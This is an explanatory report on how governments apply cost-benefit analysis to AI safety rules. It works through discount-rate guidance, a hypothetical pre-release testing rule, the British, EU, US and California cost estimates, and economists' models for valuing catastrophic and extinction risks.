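# Cost-benefit analysis of AI safety rules before the products exist

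## What regulators weigh, and what is missing before a product exists

Governments use cost-benefit analysis to compare everything a rule would gain and lose, in money where possible, against a world without the rule. Executive Order 12866 has required US federal agencies to assess their major regulations this way since 1993, and earlier orders required it before that (Robinson 2025, *Guidance Is Not Enough*). The threshold for a full analysis is fairly low. *Regulatory Impact Analysis*, a guide for agencies, puts it at an effect on the economy of $100 million or more a year, or a material harm to such things as jobs, competition or public health.

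Most rules concern things that already exist. An agency that tightens a standard for car brakes can count past crashes and ask manufacturers what the new part costs. A safety rule for advanced AI may have to be written before the systems it covers exist and before anyone has suffered the harm it targets. Gibson and Tang, of the Harvard Kennedy School, argue that standard cost-benefit analysis suits such rules poorly because both costs and benefits are very uncertain and because the harm could be what they call near-existential.

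### How the comparison works

An analysis starts from a reason for acting, usually a market failure such as a harm that falls on people other than the firm and its customers. The analyst then describes the baseline, which is the world as it would be without the rule, including what firms would do anyway. If AI developers already run half of the tests that a rule would require, the analyst counts the benefits and costs of only the other half. Hay and Xie (2023), in *Circular A-4*, point to draft US guidance from 2023 under which a harm that would grow worse over time should grow worse in the baseline too. This matters for AI because its abilities increase from one year to the next.

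The analyst compares several alternatives with the baseline. The same draft recommended at least three: the agency's preferred option, a stricter one that would probably cost more, and a looser one. For a rule on testing AI systems, the stricter option might add outside inspection of the results, and the looser one might exempt small developers.

The benefit of a safety rule is the death and destruction it prevents relative to the baseline. Nobody observes this benefit directly. The cost is compliance plus any good the rule delays or prevents, such as a medical discovery that arrives a year late. Robinson suggests counting only the inputs a rule requires as costs and subtracting any offsetting harm from the benefits. This changes the ratio of benefits to costs but not the net benefit. If a rule prevents $5 billion of harm, requires $2 billion of compliance and loses $1 billion of good, the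 net benefit is $2 billion under either method, but the ratio is 1.67 under the first and 2 under Robinson's.

Analysts express a rule's effects in money where they can (monetised effects). Where they cannot, they use another number, such as hospital admissions (quantified effects), or, failing that, words (unquantified effects). Estimates are often incomplete even for ordinary rules. According to Robinson, the analyses of many major US regulations lack reasonably complete estimates of benefits and costs, and some contain no numerical estimate of benefits.

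Agencies express deaths in the same unit as repair bills by using the value of a statistical life, which is the total a group would pay to eliminate small risks that add up to one expected death. If each of 100,000 people would pay $130 to eliminate a 1-in-100,000 chance of dying, the value of a statistical life for that group is $13 million. Economists infer these values largely from the extra pay in dangerous jobs, and they dispute whether a figure based on small, separate risks applies to a disaster that kills tens of thousands of people at once.

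Costs and benefits also fall in different years. Discounting converts future sums into present values. At a yearly rate r, a loss of X t years from now counts today as X / (1 + r)^t.

### The example rule

A hypothetical rule with invented figures illustrates the difficulty. Developers of the most capable AI systems must test each new system for dangerous abilities and failures before release. The testing costs $2 billion a year, which for simplicity stands for the rule's whole cost, including delay. The rule targets one kind of accident, which would kill 50,000 people and destroy $350 billion of property. At $13 million a life, the deaths come to $650 billion, so the total loss, L, is $1 trillion.

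Let p be the probability in any year of the accident in the baseline, and e the share of that risk that testing removes. Expected loss is the probability of a harm multiplied by its size, so without the rule it is p × L a year, and with the rule it is p × (1 − e) × L. The difference between the two is the expected yearly benefit:

p × e × L

Both p and e are unknown, and whether the rule's benefit exceeds its cost depends on them. With p at 1 in 1,000 and e at one tenth, the expected benefit is $100 million a year, a twentieth of the cost. With p at 1 in 100 and e at one half, it is $5 billion, two and a half times the cost. Neither pair of values is absurd. Break-even analysis starts with the cost and calculates the benefit the rule would need, but someone still has to judge whether the required values are plausible.

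### The governing guidance

US agencies follow Circular A-4, issued by the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the presidential office that oversees their analyses. OMB issued the first version in 2003 and a heavily revised one in November 2023. The revision applied to proposed rules from 1 March 2024 until February 2025, when OMB rescinded it and reinstated the 2003 text (Febrizio, Hay and Xie, 2025, *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*). The reinstating memorandum is dated 12 February 2025. OMB listed no later memorandum on Circular A-4 through June 2026, so the 2003 text still applied then.

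The two versions differ most visibly on discounting. Under the 2003 text, agencies calculate everything twice, at 3% and at 7%. Hay and Xie trace the 3% to the real return on ten-year Treasury notes between 1973 and 2002, a measure of how people trade consumption now against consumption later. The 7% is an estimate of the average pre-tax return on private capital, or what the money might have earned had firms invested it. It comes from a companion document, Circular A-94 of 1992, which Vought, as OMB's director, also restored in *Rescission and Reinstatement of Circular No. A-94* (2025).

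The 2023 revision set a single default discount rate of 2.0%. OMB recalculated the Treasury return for 1993 to 2022, which gave 1.7%, and then added 0.3 percentage points because it switched to a different inflation index. Agencies were to convert effects on investment into equivalent amounts of consumption before discounting. The default rate declined gradually for the distant future, reaching 1.1% in the 2160s. Cordes (2026), who peer-reviewed the draft for OMB, objected in *Revision of Circular A-4 Is Warranted to Reflect the Advances in Scholarship* that monetary policy had held Treasury rates down for part of the period, and suggested a default of 3%, with 2% as the low value and 4% or 5% as the high one.

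For harms that lie far off, the choice of rate can swamp everything else in the analysis. A loss of $1 trillion has these present values at constant rates:

| Years until the loss | At 2% | At 3% | At 7% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $820 billion | $744 billion | $508 billion |
| 30 | $552 billion | $412 billion | $131 billion |
| 100 | $138 billion | $52 billion | $1.2 billion |

At a 7% discount rate, a government should not spend even $2 billion today to prevent, with certainty, a trillion-dollar disaster a century from now. But the 2003 text lets agencies use rates of 1% to 3% for effects on later generations. In the example rule, the rate matters if testing today mainly improves safety decades later. If each year's testing guards against accidents in that same year, the rate doesn't change whether benefits exceed costs, because it shrinks both by the same factor.

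The versions also treat uncertain losses differently. Under the 2003 text, agencies generally assume risk neutrality, so a 1-in-1,000 chance of losing $1 trillion counts the same as a certain loss of $1 billion. In 2023, OMB dropped that presumption and showed agencies how to adjust for risk aversion, on the assumption that a dollar matters more to people who have less. OMB set the elasticity for this effect at 1.4, so a dollar lost by someone whose income has halved counts about 2.6 times as much as a dollar lost at full income. The adjustment is small for a loss spread thinly over a population and large for one that ruins its victims. It therefore tends to raise the value of preventing severe harm, meaning loss on a national scale, from tens of thousands of deaths up to human extinction.

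The estimate also depends on whose losses agencies count. Agencies using the 2003 text focus on effects on US citizens and residents and report effects abroad separately, whereas the 2023 revision allowed them to count effects worldwide in some cases. If 20,000 of the 50,000 victims in the example lived abroad, the main estimate of the loss would fall by $260 billion under the 2003 text.

The 2003 text does not explicitly discuss catastrophic risk. In *Catastrophic risk, uncertainty, and agency analysis*, Phillips-Robins (2022) drafted an amendment to add such a discussion. Agencies would still quantify policies against extreme risks, but they would also give a full written justification, because a figure that multiplies a very low probability by an enormous loss is a poor basis for a decision on its own. During the consultation on the 2023 draft, LawAI, a research institute on law and AI,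 asked OMB to clarify that the "important" and "likely" effects agencies must consider include very unlikely catastrophic threats. The return to the 2003 text leaves agencies without specific instructions on catastrophic risk.

Even a favourable analysis may not be enough to get a rule issued. Under the current administration's "one-in, ten-out" policy, agencies must offset each new significant rule with larger cuts elsewhere. *The Regulatory Costberg is melting* (2026), from the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a think tank that campaigns against regulation, cites a survey that found 59 significant deregulatory actions and 28 regulatory ones.

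The British equivalent is the Treasury's Green Book, which uses a discount rate of 3.5%. Cordes breaks this down into 1.5% for pure impatience and 2% for expected growth in incomes. Under its Better Regulation guidelines, the European Commission prepares an impact assessment for proposals likely to have significant economic, social or environmental effects. The assessment includes a baseline and several policy options.

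### Four unknowns

All of this guidance works only if the analyst has inputs for the formula. Four things are missing for a product that does not exist, and the example rule supplies two of them by assumption.

One missing input is the list of harms. Analysts can't give L a value until someone has named the accident and described its size. The $1 trillion in the example is exact only because it is assumed. Analysts can draw the list for cars or drugs from records of past injuries, but for an unbuilt AI system they have to imagine it, and any harm they leave out counts as zero in the total.

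The probability p is even harder to estimate, because a clean record is weak evidence about rare events. Ten years without an accident would be compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with a yearly probability as high as 26%. Lowering that limit to 1 in 1,000 from the accident record alone would take about 3,000 accident-free years with the same kind of system, but AI developers replace their systems every few months. Agencies sometimes respond to this uncertainty by leaving the risk out of their analysis. Phillips-Robins notes that the US Supreme Court has, in some circumstances, let them treat small and uncertain risks of disaster as zero.

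People easily forget e, the share of the risk that the rule removes, when they argue about p. It is a product of several guesses. Suppose that the developers covered by the rule account for 80% of the risk, that a test has a 50% chance of revealing the fatal flaw, and that a developer who learns of the flaw corrects it 75% of the time. Then e is 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.75, or 30%. Nobody can measure the test's chance of revealing the flaw before both the system and the test exist. The other two figures depend on how firms behave, and OMB's 2023 draft included a warning against assuming full compliance where it is unlikely.

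Cost is in part easier to estimate than the other three, because a developer can price staff and computing time. But the cost also includes the good that a rule delays. To value a six-month delay, an analyst must know what the system would have done for its users in those months, which takes as much foresight about an unbuilt product as estimating the rule's benefit. An assessment that gives a precise figure for compliance but describes the benefit only in words can therefore make the cost seem better known than it is. The unknowns are also linked, since a more capable system may be both more likely to cause the accident and more valuable to have early.

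### Risk, uncertain probabilities and unimagined events

Risk, in the narrow sense, means that the probabilities are known, as they roughly are for an insurer of house fires. Analysts are in a worse position when they can describe an event but cannot agree how likely it is. John Maynard Keynes wrote in 1937 that for some matters, including a European war and the obsolescence of a new invention, there is "no scientific basis on which to form any calculable probability whatever". Their position is worse still when nobody has imagined the event, because then they cannot list it. When analysts cannot agree on probabilities or cannot list the possible events, they usually call the situation deep uncertainty.

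The accident in the example rule is a described event, but its probability is disputed. Suppose that half of a panel of experts puts p at 1 in 10,000, the other half puts it at 1 in 100, and all accept that testing would halve the risk. The expected benefit is $50 million a year on the first group's estimate and $5 billion on the second's. The average is about $2.5 billion, so the rule passes. Almost all of that comes from the second group's estimate, though, and an official who gave that estimate a weight of one third instead of one half would get about $1.7 billion and reject the rule. An official can always compute an average here, but the result depends on a judgement about which experts to believe.

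Some economists think the distinction between risk and uncertainty makes no practical difference. Milton Friedman argued that we may treat people as if they assigned a probability to every conceivable event, because they act as though they did. For example, passengers who say that no one can know the chance of an attack on the subway still take the train. Another argument, known as the Dutch book, is that a person whose betting odds break the laws of probability will accept a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. Phillips-Robins extends this reasoning to policymakers. An agency that refuses to put a number on p must still either issue the rule or not, and either choice implies some view of p × e. That is a good reason to state the number openly, but not to trust it, since a regulator who sets p at 1 in 100 and one who sets it at 1 in 10,000 can both be consistent.

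The argument also doesn't cover events that no one has imagined, because no one can offer a bet on something that hasn't been described. The analysis therefore has no p or L for them. With a new technology, leaving them out could bias the result in either direction. Unforeseen accidents would add to the benefit of any testing that happened to catch them, and unforeseen uses would add to the cost of delay.

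## Estimating what a rule costs: the official assessments of AI rules

Governments have already assessed several AI rules. None would have required developers to test their most capable systems for dangerous abilities, as the example rule does, but officials also had to estimate the cost of duties that few firms had yet carried out, for products that kept changing. They mostly estimated compliance costs in money and described the harm avoided in words.

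### The British assessment of 2023

The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *UK Artificial Intelligence Regulation Impact Assessment* (2023) compares three options with doing nothing. The loosest would have existing regulators apply voluntary principles to AI. Under the government's preferred option, those regulators would also have a legal duty to consider the principles, and a central team would support them. The strictest option would create a new AI regulator and copy the EU's draft AI Act, which banned some uses of AI and imposed duties on high-risk systems. The assessment's totals cover ten years at a discount rate of 3.5%.

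| Option | Monetised cost | Monetised benefit | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary principles | £203.4 million | £35.9 million | −£167.6 million |
| Legal duty on regulators (preferred) | £387.0 million | £35.9 million | −£351.1 million |
| New regulator, EU-style duties | £7,566.7 million | £56.7 million | −£7,510.1 million |

On these figures alone, doing nothing was the best option. The government preferred an option that loses twice as much money as the voluntary one because officials also weighed effects that they had rated in words and left out of the totals. They rated the reduction in AI risks and harms "low" for the voluntary principles, "medium" for the preferred option and "high" for the strictest, which they thought would benefit consumers most.

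Compliance makes up £6,664.0 million of the strictest option's cost. Officials estimated this figure by multiplying the number of firms by the number of AI systems per firm, the share of firms in each risk category and the cost per system. They put the cost at £36,981 for a high-risk system and £3,305 for a less risky system that interacts with people. They assumed that 8.1% of firms supply high-risk systems and 39% supply the less risky kind.

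Firms outside the AI industry bear most of the estimated compliance cost. In the sample calculation for 2023, the 3,388 firms whose main business is AI pay £48.8 million, while the roughly 573,000 other firms that use AI pay £512.8 million. Officials assumed that 40% of these other firms would have to act, roughly the share that builds AI in-house, and that each would pay half as much per system as an AI firm. Both figures carry the remark "No evidence to support this estimate" in the department's log of assumptions. More than nine tenths of that year's compliance cost therefore depends on two guesses. Officials had even less basis for estimating the cost of the preferred option, which placed no new duties on firms. They assumed, again without evidence, that compliance would cost 10% as much per system as under the EU-style duties.

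Officials estimated the cost of the bans separately. They estimated that 3.25% of AI firms, or 110 firms, would sell something the strictest option prohibits. At an average revenue of £3.4 million and a profit margin of 10%, those firms would lose about £37 million of profit a year. Frontier Economics' *Evidence to Support the Analysis of Impacts for AI Governance* (2023), the study behind the assessment, concluded that bans would reduce the value of the AI market far more than any other measure. Bans look minor in the government's totals partly because officials counted only the profit on the lost sales and left out customers' losses.

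The one benefit that officials expressed in money was extra demand for AI from greater public trust. They asked experts how far each option would raise trust on a five-point scale, and the answer for the strictest was 0.08 points. They applied 40% of that to perceived risk, since they thought two of the five sources of risk in the literature were relevant to AI regulation. A study of online shopping supplied the link between perceived risk and the intention to buy, a coefficient of 0.117. With AI revenues of £11,232 million and a 10% profit margin, the gain for 2023 is:

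0.08 × 0.40 × 0.117 × £11,232 million × 0.10 = £4.2 million

Greater willingness to share data added another £0.1 million. When officials tried more pessimistic and more optimistic inputs, the strictest option's ten-year benefit ranged from £7.6 million to £187.8 million, at most a fortieth of the cost.

This benefit has very little to do with safety, because a prevented accident would add to it only if customers bought more AI as a result. If officials had assessed the example rule in the same way, they would have rated it "high" because of the 50,000 deaths but added nothing to the total for them.

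The department did try to price one harm. It started from an estimate that workplace discrimination costs the British economy £127 billion, and assumed that AI caused 1% of this and that regulation would cut the probability of a discriminatory outcome by 10%. This gave a benefit of roughly £100 million, an illustrative figure larger than the total monetised benefit of any of the three options. Officials left it out of the totals, and they could not say what period it covered because the original study was no longer available online.

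Their tests of the cost figures gave equally wide ranges. In a survey, 33% of respondents thought the EU's draft might class their systems as high-risk. When officials used 33% instead of 8%, the strictest option's compliance cost rose to £21,015.0 million. They treated this uncertainty as a further reason to avoid strict duties. But the unpriced harm could also be larger than they supposed, which would favour strict duties. The government planned to launch the principles without legislation and add the legal duty later if monitoring showed a need.

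### The EU's AI Act

The European Commission had assessed its proposal for the AI Act two years earlier. It used the Standard Cost Model, in which analysts estimate how many hours each duty takes and multiply by a typical wage. For an average AI system, which it assumed costs €170,000 to develop, the results were:

| Duty | Cost per system | In the Commission's main estimate? |
|---|---|---|
| Data quality | €2,763 | About two thirds |
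| Documentation and traceability | €4,390 | About two thirds |
| Information for users | €3,627 | About two thirds |
| Robustness and accuracy | €10,733 | No |
| Human oversight | €7,764 | No |

All five duties together come to €29,277, or 17% of the development cost. DataGuidance's *EU*, a news item on the Commission's supporting study, also gives 17% as the study's estimate of compliance costs. The Commission's main estimate was 4–5%. The Commission left out robustness and accuracy because a competent firm already checks that its product works, and it treated human oversight as a running cost for the system's users. It then cut the remainder by about a third to account for other things firms would do anyway, which left €6,000 to €7,000 per system.

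The Commission estimated the total by applying its 4–5% to a forecast of up to €65 billion of AI investment in 2025, which gave about €3 billion if every system had to comply. It guessed that 5% to 15% of systems would count as high-risk, which reduced the cost to between €100 million and €500 million, plus around €100 million for checking compliance. The Commission made this guess before legislators had settled the list of high-risk uses.

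British officials took most of their assumptions from the same supporting study, but estimated a cost of £36,981 per high-risk system. That is about €42,000 at the exchange rate they used, roughly six times the Commission's figure. The British total included testing, human oversight and formal assessment of each system. The estimates differ mainly because British officials and the Commission used different baselines for how much of this work to attribute to the rule.

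Critics and Commission staff disagreed about whether to count the cost of setting up a quality management system, which can be hundreds of thousands of euros. In ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021), Ben Mueller of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, defended a higher estimate that included it. Commission staff replied that most companies making AI already have such a system and that counting it would be "misleading". Either side could be right about a particular firm, since a medical-device maker probably has one and a new software company may not. Voss (2022), a member of the European Parliament, pointed to the other weakness, that nobody knew the true share of high-risk systems.

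The European Commission's internal reviewers, the Regulatory Scrutiny Board, were not satisfied with the cost figures either. The *Regulatory Scrutiny Board Opinion* (2021) explains why the board rejected a first draft in December 2020 and then accepted a revised one. Even when it accepted the revision, the board objected that the report did not clearly justify its cost levels or give their sources. The accompanying table of benefits lists the reduction in risks to safety and fundamental rights as "Not quantifiable", and the board did not ask for a number in either opinion.

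Before the AI Act entered into force in August 2024, legislators added duties for general-purpose AI models, the kind behind chatbots. These duties are closer to the example rule than anything in the original proposal, but the 2021 figures do not cover them.

Most of the Act's high-risk duties had not yet begun to apply when the Commission proposed loosening it in November 2025. The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) projected savings of €297.2 million to €433.2 million for businesses and public authorities. According to Eunews (2025), simpler documentation for smaller firms would save at least €225 million a year. The wider package of changes to digital rules that included this proposal could save businesses up to €5 billion in administrative costs by 2029, according to the European Commission's *Simpler digital rules to help EU businesses grow* (2025).

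Trimming the Act is projected to save about as much as the Commission originally estimated the high-risk duties would cost in a year. The comparison is loose, since the final Act is broader than the proposal, but it suggests that the original estimate was low. The Commission made no formal impact assessment of the changes, arguing that they were technical and left no real policy options to compare.

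The amendment came into force in July 2026 and postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027 and August 2028, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). This also delayed whatever protection the duties would give, but the delay did not appear as a cost because nobody had put a value on that protection.

### Two American estimates

The US Commerce Department came closer to regulating the developers that the example rule covers. In September 2024, its Bureau of Industry and Security proposed *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models*. The rule would have required companies to report to the bureau every quarter if they trained AI models or acquired computing clusters above a certain size.

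The bureau expected that zero to 15 companies would have to file the reports, which would take 5,000 hours a year in total. Rinehart (2025), in *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?*, calculates this as 333 hours a company and notes that the bureau did not convert the hours into dollars. At $100 an hour, the rule would cost $500,000 a year. Three industry groups, including the US Chamber of Commerce, objected that the estimate was much too low, and one executive put the cost at $570,000 to $815,500 for each company. For 15 companies, that is about $9 million to $12 million.

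Even the higher figure is much smaller than the $2 billion for the example rule, because companies would have had to file reports but not run new tests. The Bureau of Industry and Security described the benefit only in words, calling the information vital for making sure that AI is safe and reliable, can withstand cyberattacks and is hard for adversaries to misuse.

The proposal relied on an executive order that President Biden signed in October 2023. *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in the AGORA database of AI laws, lists the rule as still unfinished in November 2024. President Trump revoked the executive order in January 2025.

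California's rules on automated decisions require businesses that use software to make significant decisions about people, such as who gets a loan or a job, to tell those people and let them opt out. Other parts of the package require risk assessments and cybersecurity audits. The state commissioned economists to estimate the cost. Rinehart, who writes for the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, goes through their arithmetic.

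After interviewing people in industry, the economists estimated that each business would spend 120 hours on risk assessments in the first year. At a blended wage of $56.40 an hour, that comes to $6,768. They did not know how many of the 52,326 businesses under California's privacy law would have to comply, so they calculated the cost for a quarter, a half and all of them, and averaged the results to get $207 million. For automated decisions, they used their own judgement to assume 240 to 360 hours of extra work by a programmer, which gave $835 million. With the cybersecurity audits and other changes, the first-year total was about $3.4 billion.

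Rinehart objects to the averaging because he thinks the top estimate for a rule meant for every business should include every business. For the risk assessments, that estimate would be $354 million. He also notes that small firms may have to hire consultants, and that a cybersecurity consultant costs about $148 an hour. Both points are fair, but his ten-year totals are less convincing. He puts the official cost of the risk assessments at $4 billion to $7 billion, but the yearly figures he quotes, $207 million at first and then at most $62 million, add up to less than $0.8 billion over ten years, even without discounting.

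He also asked three chatbots to estimate the hours as if they were compliance officers. Two gave 400 to 580 hours for the first year of risk assessments, and the third gave 90 to 250. Nobody has compared those answers with the time firms spend, so they're weak evidence that the official figure is wrong. California later narrowed the rules, and they took effect on 1 January 2026.

### How advance estimates compare with outcomes

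Officials can check a cost estimate once firms have complied, but they can rarely check an estimate of the disasters a rule prevents. They don't check costs often, and the results are mixed when they do. Rinehart cites a 2018 review by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor of federal agencies, that covered 200 official estimates of paperwork. One agency had underestimated the burden by as much as $270 million, while another estimate was too high by more than 12 million hours. Many of the figures came from the personal judgement of staff.

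*On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates* (Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson, 2000) compared forecasts with later findings for 28 rules, many of them American environmental and workplace rules. Regulators had overestimated the total cost of 14 rules and underestimated it for only 3. Their estimates of the cost per unit, such as a ton of pollution removed, showed much less bias. Totals were often too high because the rules achieved less than regulators expected, and in those cases the benefits probably fell short too. This record therefore doesn't justify lowering the estimated cost of an AI rule without also reconsidering its estimated benefit.

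Estimates for digital rules in Europe have erred in the other direction. Voss complains that the European Commission's assessment of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, counted what firms would save from having one law across Europe but not what they would pay to comply. In its AI Act assessment, the Commission cited a later survey in which 40% of small and medium-sized firms had spent more than €10,000 on GDPR compliance in the first year, and 16% had spent more than €50,000.

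The average cost of a rule can differ greatly from what individual firms pay. For example, officials estimated in 2014 that a cookie banner, which asks a website's visitors for consent, would cost about €900 per website. When the European Commission reviewed the rules in 2025, it converted this to €400 a year at current prices. Small firms reported costs of €100 to €2,000 a year, but a business association put the cost for a medium-sized publisher at €100,000 to €500,000. The Commission kept €400 as its average, which gives €1.64 billion a year for all websites.

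It also made a rough estimate that Europeans spend about 334 million hours a year on banners, at 3.5 seconds each. That time is worth €3.36 billion to €5.6 billion if an hour of leisure is worth 30% to 50% of the average hourly wage. The per-website figure from 2014 covered only legal advice and technical changes, so it left out users' time, a cost at least twice as large as the one it counted. The largest cost of AI testing may likewise fall on the users who wait for a product rather than on the firm that tests it.

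### Products that never arrive

The opportunity cost of a choice is the value of what people give up by making it. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that lawmakers should judge AI regulation mainly by this cost. In the short run, it includes the expense of administering a rule and the output that firms lose. In the long run, it is the products that nobody builds because regulation discouraged them. Cato cites projections by Goldman Sachs and other financial institutions that AI could add 2% to 10% to world GDP within a few years.

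If those projections are even roughly right, a small delay is expensive. Suppose each year's new AI systems are worth $200 billion a year more to their users than the systems they replace. If testing delays them all by a month, users lose about $17 billion, over eight times the $2 billion assumed cost of the example rule. A delay of just under four days would cost users $2 billion. The assumed cost is therefore plausible only if developers can do most of the testing while they are still building the system.

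The argument has limits. A rule's cost includes only the delay it adds to what developers' own testing already causes. Delaying a product also costs less than preventing it. In the example, a month's delay costs $17 billion once for each year's systems, whereas a rule that stopped developers from building them would cost $200 billion every year. Cato's long-run claim is about products that developers decide not to build, and it is much harder to test because no one can observe those products. Some of them would also have done harm, and avoiding that harm is part of the rule's benefit.

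### The claim that costly rules kill

Some opponents of regulation argue that its economic cost leads to deaths. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Important question*, a commentary on draft White House guidance about government use of AI, argues that rules make people poorer, and that poorer people spend less on things that keep them alive, such as a healthier lifestyle or home security. It estimates that about $75 million in lost income leads to one additional expected death, so a rule that costs more than that for each life it saves would cause more deaths than it prevents.

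By this measure, the $2 billion yearly cost of the example rule would cause about 27 deaths a year. If the yearly probability of the accident, p, is 1 in 1,000 and testing removes a tenth of the risk, the rule prevents five expected deaths a year, fewer than it causes. If p is 1 in 100 and testing removes half the risk, the rule prevents 250 expected deaths a year.

CEI further argues that the deaths increase over time, because money spent on compliance would otherwise have earned investment returns. In its example, a rule costs $1 billion and saves 50 lives. Three quarters of the money would have earned 7% a year, while the income loss that causes one death rises by 2% a year. CEI concludes that the deaths caused exceed the lives saved after about ten years. Simple compounding with those figures gives only about 20 deaths after ten years, and it takes more than 30 years to reach 50.

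One reply is that the $75 million threshold is doubtful because it relies on a link between income and death that arises partly because poverty makes people ill and partly because illness makes people poor. If analysts attribute too much of the link to poverty, they'll set the threshold too low and predict too many deaths. Another reply, that compliance spending is income for testers and auditors, is weaker because those people could have produced something else.

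The mortality test also adds little to ordinary cost-benefit analysis. At a value of $13 million per statistical life, a rule whose only benefit is saving lives passes the ordinary analysis only if it costs less than $13 million per life saved, which is far below the mortality test's $75 million threshold. Only a rule with other benefits could pass the ordinary analysis and fail the mortality test. An agency that added the predicted deaths to the money cost would also count part of the loss twice, because the money cost already includes whatever people would have spent on their own safety.

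Finally, if lost income causes deaths, income lost in a disaster does too. At one death per $75 million lost, the $350 billion of property destroyed in the example accident would cause more than 4,600 further deaths. An analyst who counts 27 deaths a year against the rule should also count in its favor the share of these further deaths that it would prevent.

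## Valuing severe losses of low or unknown probability

British and EU officials' estimates of the cost of bringing a high-risk AI system into compliance differed by a factor of about six. Estimates of a safety rule's benefit can differ by far more, because analysts multiply a poorly known probability by a very large loss. In the example rule, where the loss is $1 trillion, if analysts misjudge the yearly reduction in risk from testing by one in a million, the expected benefit changes by $1 million, which hardly matters. If the accident killed everyone in the United States, about 330 million people, the loss at $13 million a life would be about $4,300 trillion. The same error would then change the expected benefit by $4.3 billion, more than twice the rule's total cost.

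Nobody can estimate the chance of an unprecedented accident to within one in a million, whether from expert judgment, market prices or past records. Some economists and philosophers conclude from the size of the loss that governments should spend much more on preventing catastrophes, while others conclude that multiplying the loss by its estimated probability is no longer a sound basis for a decision.

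### The argument from ordinary cost-benefit analysis

Concern about human extinction often rests on the value of all the people who might live in the future. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, argue that governments don't need that premise, because the risk to people alive today is enough. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people, and reason as follows:

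1. The chance of a global catastrophe in the next century is at least 17%. This combines estimates by the philosopher Toby Ord of 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for full-scale nuclear war. If the risk is the same in every decade, it is about 1.85% in the next one.
2. A package of preventive measures costing less than $400 billion would lower the coming decade's risk by at least 0.1 percentage points.
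3. A catastrophe would kill at least five ninths of humanity, so this reduction would save about 181,500 American lives in expectation.
4. At $7 million per statistical life, the lowest figure the US Department of Transportation uses, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
5. If the government pays everything at the start and the risk falls only at the end of the decade, discounting at 7% reduces the benefit to $646 billion, which still exceeds the cost.

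With inputs they consider more realistic (a reduction of 0.5 points, $11.8 million a life and a 3% discount rate), the benefit is about $8 trillion, over 20 times the cost. They also calculate that Americans already alive would receive about 80% of the years of life saved, so the cautious estimate is still $517 billion if later generations are excluded.

The calculation doesn't use the 17% from the first step. That figure only makes the second step plausible, since 0.1 percentage points is about a twentieth of the decade's risk. The second step is the weakest. Shulman and Thornley defend it by imagining a huge set of worlds that fit the present evidence and claiming that the measures would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in 1,000 of them. This explains what the probability means but gives no evidence that it is correct.

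A package of measures can also pass a cost-benefit test even if some of its parts would fail. AI safety and governance account for at most $10 billion of the $400 billion, and most of the rest goes to biosecurity. On the cautious figures, the AI part would pay for itself if it lowered the risk by about 1 in 65,000, but nobody has shown that it would lower the risk by that much. The measures also overlap, so adopting one can reduce the benefit of another. In Shulman and Thornley's example, an engineered pathogen has a 10% chance of infecting more than 1,000 people and, if it does, a 10% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, so the total risk is 1%. Halving either chance alone lowers the total risk by 0.5 percentage points, but then halving the other lowers it by only another 0.25.

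The result also depends on the country's size and wealth. Britain has about 69 million people, and its government values a statistical life at roughly £2 million. The same 0.1-point reduction would save about 38,000 British lives in expectation, worth £76 billion before discounting. The package would cost about £300 billion, so Britain would reject it, although the measures and the danger are the same. Shulman and Thornley answer that countries could share the cost. They're right that a coalition could afford measures that no member would buy alone, but each country would still prefer the others to pay.

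Even in the United States, such calculations seldom lead to a rule. In *Catastrophic Risk Review*, Livermore (2022) explains that the White House office reviewing cost-benefit analyses mostly waits for agencies to propose something. If an agency makes no proposal, nobody has to analyse the cost of inaction. Livermore suggests that the office itself search for worthwhile measures against catastrophic risks.

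### Jones's calculation for AI

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the Stanford economist Jones (2025) starts from the COVID-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up about 4% of its GDP in response to a disease with a mortality rate of around 0.3%. He thinks this shows that people will make large sacrifices to avoid death, though he doesn't claim that 4% was the right amount. If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 a person, which is more than a year's GDP per head.

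In his model, a typical person divides income y between consumption c and spending on safety x. The person chooses x to maximise

u(c) + (1 − δ(x)) × β × V

where u(c) is the satisfaction from consuming now, δ(x) is the risk of extinction, V is the value of the rest of life and β discounts the future. Safety spending reduces the risk according to

δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αx)

Here δ₀ is the risk without any spending, φ is the share of it that spending could ever remove, and α measures how effective the spending is. In the main case, the risk is 1% over the coming decade and half of it is removable. Spending a whole year's GDP would eliminate half of the removable part. Future generations count for nothing. The best choice is then to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. Jones also changed one assumption at a time:

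| Change from the main case | Best spending, share of GDP a year |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8% |
| Risk is 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Risk is 2% | 23.2% |
| Only 20% of the risk is removable | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP eliminates 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3% |
| The danger comes in 20 years | 10.2% |
| Future people count as much as one present population | 29.5% |

The result is less robust than the table suggests, because larger changes in the inputs can reduce the best level of spending to zero. Jones derives an approximate test for when this happens. It multiplies the share of removable risk that spending a year's GDP would eliminate, the number of years, and the value of the removable risk in years of GDP. If the product is below 1, the best choice is to spend nothing. In the main case, the product is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6, or 3. But the 1% extinction risk used there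 is a guess, and if it were 0.1%, the product would be 0.3 and the best level of spending would fall from about a sixth of GDP to zero.

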